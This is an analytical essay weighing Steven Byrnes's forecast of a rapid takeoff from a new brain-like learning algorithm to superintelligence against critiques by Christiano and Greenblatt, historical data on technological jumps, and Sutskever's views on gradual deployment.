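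2. Once it is impressive, only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate it from superintelligence.
3. Training a system that thinks as well and as fast as a person takes roughly one gaming graphics card.
4. Training from random parameters to adult level takes a couple of weeks.
5. The whole change therefore takes 0 to 2 years. At the low end, a single training run passes from irrelevant to superintelligent within about a week.

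Byrnes argues for the first step at some length. He also gives reasons for the second, but the number is a guess, which he introduces with "I dunno, maybe". The third is another guess, which he bases on his opinions about what the brain computes and doesn't defend in the essay. The fourth assumes that the third is right and that the learner is at least 100 times faster than a person. He also guesses that the new kind of AI is 5 to 25 years away, so most of the time in his forecast passes before the two years begin.

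Thirty person-years is little enough work for fifteen researchers to finish in two years. Byrnes contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, in which the same gap takes millions of person-years. His main reason for the low estimate is that he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, and he takes the human brain as proof that this core exists. He adds that a machine with this core has easy ways to surpass people, such as more neurons, higher speed and copies that merge what they learn. Researchers stuck on a detail could look for the answer in some 100,000 papers about how the brain works.

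Byrnes's two-year forecast depends partly on its starting point, which is when the new learner becomes impressive by doing valuable work that language models can't do. Language models have improved a great deal since he wrote the essay in 2025, so the learner now has to be more capable before the two years begin. That makes a short gap between "impressive" and "superintelligent" easier to believe, but we can infer less from it about how long the learner's whole development would take.

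### Does the computation add up?

Byrnes's figures for computation and training time can be checked against each other. He expects the new learner to need a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for language models in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, which took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so the new learner would need about $2 \times 10^{22}$. He expects researchers to have at least ten H100s, a type of data-centre chip that does at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second. The training would then take

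$$\frac{2 \times 10^{22}}{10 \times 10^{15}} = 2 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or 23 days. Real training runs often get less than half of a chip's top speed, so two months is more likely. His "couple of weeks" is therefore a little optimistic but roughly consistent with the rest. (He says that someone with only one gaming card might need many months.)

The speed-up he assumes is also low for his conclusion. At 100 times human speed, twenty years of growing up would take about ten weeks. Finishing in two weeks would require about 500 times human speed.

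The much larger uncertainty is how much computation a brain does. A common but very rough figure is $10^{15}$ operations a second. Over twenty years that comes to about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 30 times Byrnes's figure. Ten H100s running at full speed would need two years to do that many, and a company with 1,000 of the chips would need a week. If this figure is correct, Byrnes could still be right about how long training would take, but he would be wrong that tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train such a system.

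### Worse versions first

Critics mostly object to the second step. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the world, so Christiano expects economic growth to speed up well before superintelligence arrives.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still very fast. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year it takes more than twenty years. He and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether there will be several years in which AI is obviously changing everything but isn't yet superintelligent.

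Small biological changes between chimpanzees and people had enormous effects, which seems to count against Christiano's view. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, he gives this argument some weight but thinks it ignores what evolution was optimising for. Evolution didn't select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could still produce a large gain in that ability. AI developers try to make every system useful, so they should find more of these gains along the way.

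Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, applied similar reasoning to the new learner in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects its first versions to be inefficient and to need huge amounts of computation. He thinks somebody will use a large cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research, and that this will happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

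Byrnes's own figures strengthen this objection. If a finished learner needs a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, a version 1,000 times less efficient needs about as much as GPT-4 did. Several companies can easily afford that. So if the inefficient version works at all, a company could run it long before anyone makes it efficient, provided someone thought it was worth trying.

Byrnes agrees that early versions will work badly, but he denies that they will be impressive. He thinks anything that could keep the learner from superintelligence would also keep it from using language or doing useful intellectual work, so it would still look like a toy. Another reader asked why most of the difficulty should come before the learner can do those things. The brain might depend on twenty separate innovations, of which a dozen are enough for an expensive or mediocre general AI. The other eight could each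 take years to find.

The same reader argued that evolution can only keep changes that help immediately, so each of the twenty parts should be useful without the later ones. Someone else replied that engineers may not rediscover the parts in the order they evolved. If you copy a modern steam engine piece by piece, it may do nothing until you add the last piece, even though simpler steam engines worked. This shows that Byrnes's pattern is possible, but it gives no reason to expect the last piece to be the one researchers are missing.

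Language models are an awkward case for Byrnes. He thinks they are very impressive but will never become superintelligent, so he already accepts that a system can do a lot of useful work and then get stuck. He explains this by saying that they get their ability from imitating people, which takes them quickly to the limit of what people know. The second step therefore depends heavily on the claim that the new learner won't learn by imitating people.

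### Could the new learner also imitate?

Greenblatt doubts that claim because developers could combine a half-finished new algorithm with a language model, or train it on human text, even if the brain doesn't learn that way. The result would be useful earlier and improve more gradually.

Byrnes replied that when Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she says "Huh?" and tries to work out what he meant, rather than repeating it in similar situations. He thinks that a surgically implanted module that made her copy Bob would get in the way of her learning, though he accepts that *predicting* what Bob would say is useful to her. Greenblatt answered that people do learn from imitation, whatever one calls it, and that language models get better at many things by training on miscellaneous code.

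The history of Go partly supports each of them. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and became stronger than its predecessors, which fits Byrnes's view that imitation isn't needed at the highest level of skill. But the version that started from human games came first and could already beat professionals. A company that wants results soon has strong reason to try the mixture, so someone will probably get something useful from it unless the new learner is quite unusual.

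### How long is the climb through the human range?

Byrnes also compares his learner to AlphaZero to argue that it takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to make it far better than any human.

Greenblatt tried to put numbers on this. He measures skill in standard deviations, a unit of spread, with about one player in 44 more than two standard deviations above average. He estimates that ten times as much computation moved AlphaZero up by 2 to 4 standard deviations. Going from a skilled player, at 2, to a strongly superhuman one, at 7.5, would then take 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. At that rate the same climb would take

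$$10^{(7.5 - 2)/1.2} \approx 38{,}000$$

times as much computation.

One version of AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of a single training run, whereas Go programs as a whole took many years to cross the human range. Those 25 hours don't include the time DeepMind spent finding a good algorithm and buying the chips, and Greenblatt warns that progress within one run can look misleadingly fast. Byrnes's shortest forecast resembles the fast progress within that run, while his critics expect something more like the slower progress of Go programs as a whole.

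Byrnes thinks it is better to compare language models to the earlier Go programs, and the new learner to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this analogy implies the wider world would change gradually. Language models would first automate a large part of human work, and the new learner would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast amounts of computation.

Much of this climb doesn't matter for the hypothesis. If a learner reached ordinary competence and stayed there for ten years, Byrnes's forecast would be wrong, but the learner could still have reached human level quickly.

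### Making the learner efficient

Byrnes can't think of a bottleneck that would hold an impressive learner back for years, but Greenblatt suggests that low efficiency could be one. Early versions might already beat people at some tasks but need 1,000 times as much computation as a human uses in a lifetime to match top experts. Closing that gap would take time, and meanwhile progress would depend on how fast companies could buy chips and, eventually, on how fast factories could make them.

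The estimates of progress in language models give some idea of how long this could take:

| Yearly saving in computation | Source of the rate | Time for a 1,000-fold saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3x | Byrnes, core algorithm only | 26 years |
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 6.3 years |
| 10x | Ho's guess, all training | 3 years |
| 16x to 60x | MIRI, catching up | 1.7 to 2.5 years |

The high estimates from MIRI count against Byrnes's claim that language models have had few algorithmic improvements since the Transformer. Yet they also imply that Greenblatt's bottleneck would disappear soonest. However, these estimates measure the progress of groups catching up to others, and the first group to build a new kind of learner would have nobody to copy.

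Byrnes thinks the thousandfold gap would not last. He expects researchers to get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they have the right basic idea, as with language models. In a note he added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he points to his later essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The essay disputes the idea that every approach to machine learning leaves room for a very large number of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and add up to orders of magnitude.

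He adds two reasons why a new learner should improve even faster than language models did. It wouldn't depend on a huge collection of training data that takes years to improve, and its training runs would be small enough for researchers to test ideas quickly.

These reasons help only if the rest of Byrnes's forecast is right. The second one assumes that training takes little compute, which is his guess from the third step. If early versions need a large cluster, experiments will be slow. Byrnes says he didn't check whether the history of image recognition is evidence against his view. Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition was about as high as the one for language models, which suggests it might be.

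### How common are sudden jumps?

Byrnes gives examples of valuable inventions that people could have made years earlier: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a redesigned baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase and the bat are weak precedents because few people were looking for them, while many well-funded researchers are looking for better learning algorithms.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps more systematically in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). For each technology, the researchers collected historical records on some measure, worked out the previous rate of progress and calculated how many years early each new record came. In their example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. That rise would have taken 100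 years at the old rate, so the new record came 95 years early.

They counted jumps equal to more than 10 years and more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. They also judged which jumps clearly departed from the earlier trend, since many old trends are too irregular to extrapolate with confidence.

| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
| --- | --- | --- |
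| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| More than 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| More than 10 years, clear break | 20 | 16 |
| More than 100 years, clear break | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last row. 32% of the trends had a large, clear jump at some point, but this is an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly (AI Impacts, 2019). *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate and quicker survey, found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those held up under closer study, the figure would be 8%.

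It isn't obvious which of these figures applies to the new learner. They cover whole histories, some of them thousands of years long, and a large jump in any single year is very rare. Only 1.4% of the new records in the data were large, clear jumps. But the forecast is about what happens once a new kind of learner arrives, which is hardly an ordinary year or record. About 10% seems a fair starting point before considering arguments specific to AI, though 2% or 30% are also defensible.

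The individual cases are more informative than the totals. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains why the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was such a big jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed. When one could, it was about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. The slower early aircraft never appeared in the transatlantic record. This is close to Byrnes's first step, where a learner improves steadily but does nothing that anyone values until it passes a threshold. However, anyone following aircraft speeds could have seen the jump coming, so people who watched the toy models might still get some warning of a takeoff of this kind.

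Other cases fit Christiano better. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, brought about 2,000 years' worth of progress in the speed of short messages. But it worked for only about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. A ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The next working cable came eight years later.

Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case that resembles a scientific discovery. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They depended on a newly discovered physical process and on a threshold, the mass of material needed for a chain reaction. But the first bomb came more than six years after the discovery of fission, and the Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, so it is a poor precedent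 for 30 person-years of work.

The history of AI contains few sudden jumps. AI Impacts looked for jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It found none in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and none when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012, though the AlexNet comparison used only two earlier years of results. However, the same improvement counts as fewer years of progress in a field that is already moving fast. If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a sudden thousandfold saving is a jump of only about six years, which the study wouldn't have counted. The lack of large jumps is therefore weaker evidence against a short takeoff than it looks.

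### A student who learns on the job

Sutskever described a more gradual route in his November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He thinks the term "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, has misled people into imagining a finished mind that can already do every job, whereas humans have a foundation of skills and learn most of what they need later. He imagines producing "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would know little at first, and its developers would send it to learn programming or medicine on the job, with a period of trial and error in each.

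Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, which is close to Byrnes's range for the arrival of his new kind of AI. But Byrnes thinks superintelligence will probably appear before anyone releases the new learner, because training would be so cheap that its developers wouldn't need revenue to pay for it, and because engineers would rather improve the system than turn it into a product. Sutskever thinks any plan will involve gradual release, which he now considers more important than he used to because people find powerful AI hard to imagine until they see it.

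Patel suggested that the copies would pool their learning. If each copy learned a different job, such as accounting or surgery, and the developer merged what they had learned, one model could do every job. He argued that such a model would in effect be superintelligent even if it never improved its own algorithm. Sutskever agreed that widespread use could bring very rapid economic growth, but he wouldn't say how rapid. He thought efficient workers would speed growth up, but that the world's size and the different speeds at which its parts move would slow it down. He also expects countries with friendlier rules to grow faster.

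Sutskever and Patel disagreed about whether one company would end up with all the skills. Sutskever expects specialisation, because a company that has used a lot of computation and experience to become excellent at one thing, such as litigation, will be hard to catch. Patel objected that a company with a human-like learner could put a copy in every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument. Patel's argument depends partly on merging skills, which works imperfectly even for a few skills in today's models, as the experiments on forgetting show.

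In this account, deployment limits how fast the learner can improve, and more chips can't fully remove that limit. Patel guessed that a new employee at Sutskever's company becomes productive within about six months. A machine could read the documents in minutes and run code much faster than a person, but it would still have to wait for colleagues to answer, customers to complain and patients to recover. The waiting might take days for programming and years for managing a hospital.

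Byrnes's example of a new subject is cryptocurrency, which a system could study by reading and experimenting with code. His forecast is more convincing for subjects like that than for jobs where the important lessons come slowly from other people.

### Companies looking for the learner

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is the clearest example of a company betting on this kind of research. He told Patel that SSI had raised $3 billion and was raising money at a $32 billion valuation when Meta tried to buy it. Sutskever refused, and one of his co-founders left for Meta. Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that larger companies divide their computation among many projects and use much of it to serve customers, so the gap in computation for research is smaller than it seems.

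Besides those facts about money, Sutskever said that SSI had made "quite good progress" over the past year, but he gave no measurements. He also declined to explain his ideas about how people generalise, because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely. Anyone can evaluate his claim that a better method exists, since it rests mainly on the human example, but he didn't say enough for outsiders to evaluate SSI's progress.

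Two younger companies have related aims. David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own experience. Flapping Airplanes is looking for ways to train models with far less data.

Whether a small company can find the algorithm depends on how much computation it takes to recognise a good idea. Sutskever noted that AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips, and that the original Transformer experiments used at most 64 chips from 2017, which he compared to about two modern ones. These examples support Byrnes's view that the crucial research could happen on modest hardware. But Patel pointed out that the Transformer became the standard only after people tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. The Transformer's advantage over older networks also grew with scale. A small team might therefore have the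 right algorithm among fifty candidates and be unable to tell which it is.

A successful release would help competitors even if its inventor kept the method secret. Sutskever doesn't think they would see how it worked, but they would know that something different was possible and would try to figure it out. He expects several powerful systems to appear at roughly the same time.

### What would set the pace

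The forecasts differ mostly in what they treat as scarce:

| Forecast | What takes the most time | What it assumes is plentiful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Byrnes | Finding the central insight | Computation, later improvements, experience |
| Greenblatt | Making the method efficient, and getting enough chips until then | Experience, for the most part |
| Christiano | Many successive improvements | Developers who want to use each one |
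| Sutskever | Finding the insight, then time in the world | Computation for research |

For skills with few records or slow feedback, the availability of data could hold back all four.

The first capable version of a new learner would help show which account is right. If it costs a few thousand dollars to train and its developers improve it dramatically within months, Byrnes would be right about what is scarce, and anyone waiting for a long period of useful but mediocre versions would have waited too long. If it costs a billion dollars and does some jobs well and others badly, Greenblatt's account would fit better, and the time to human level would depend on how fast the cost fell. If it is cheap and obviously clever but still needs months in each new job, however many chips its developers give it, Sutskever's account would fit best.
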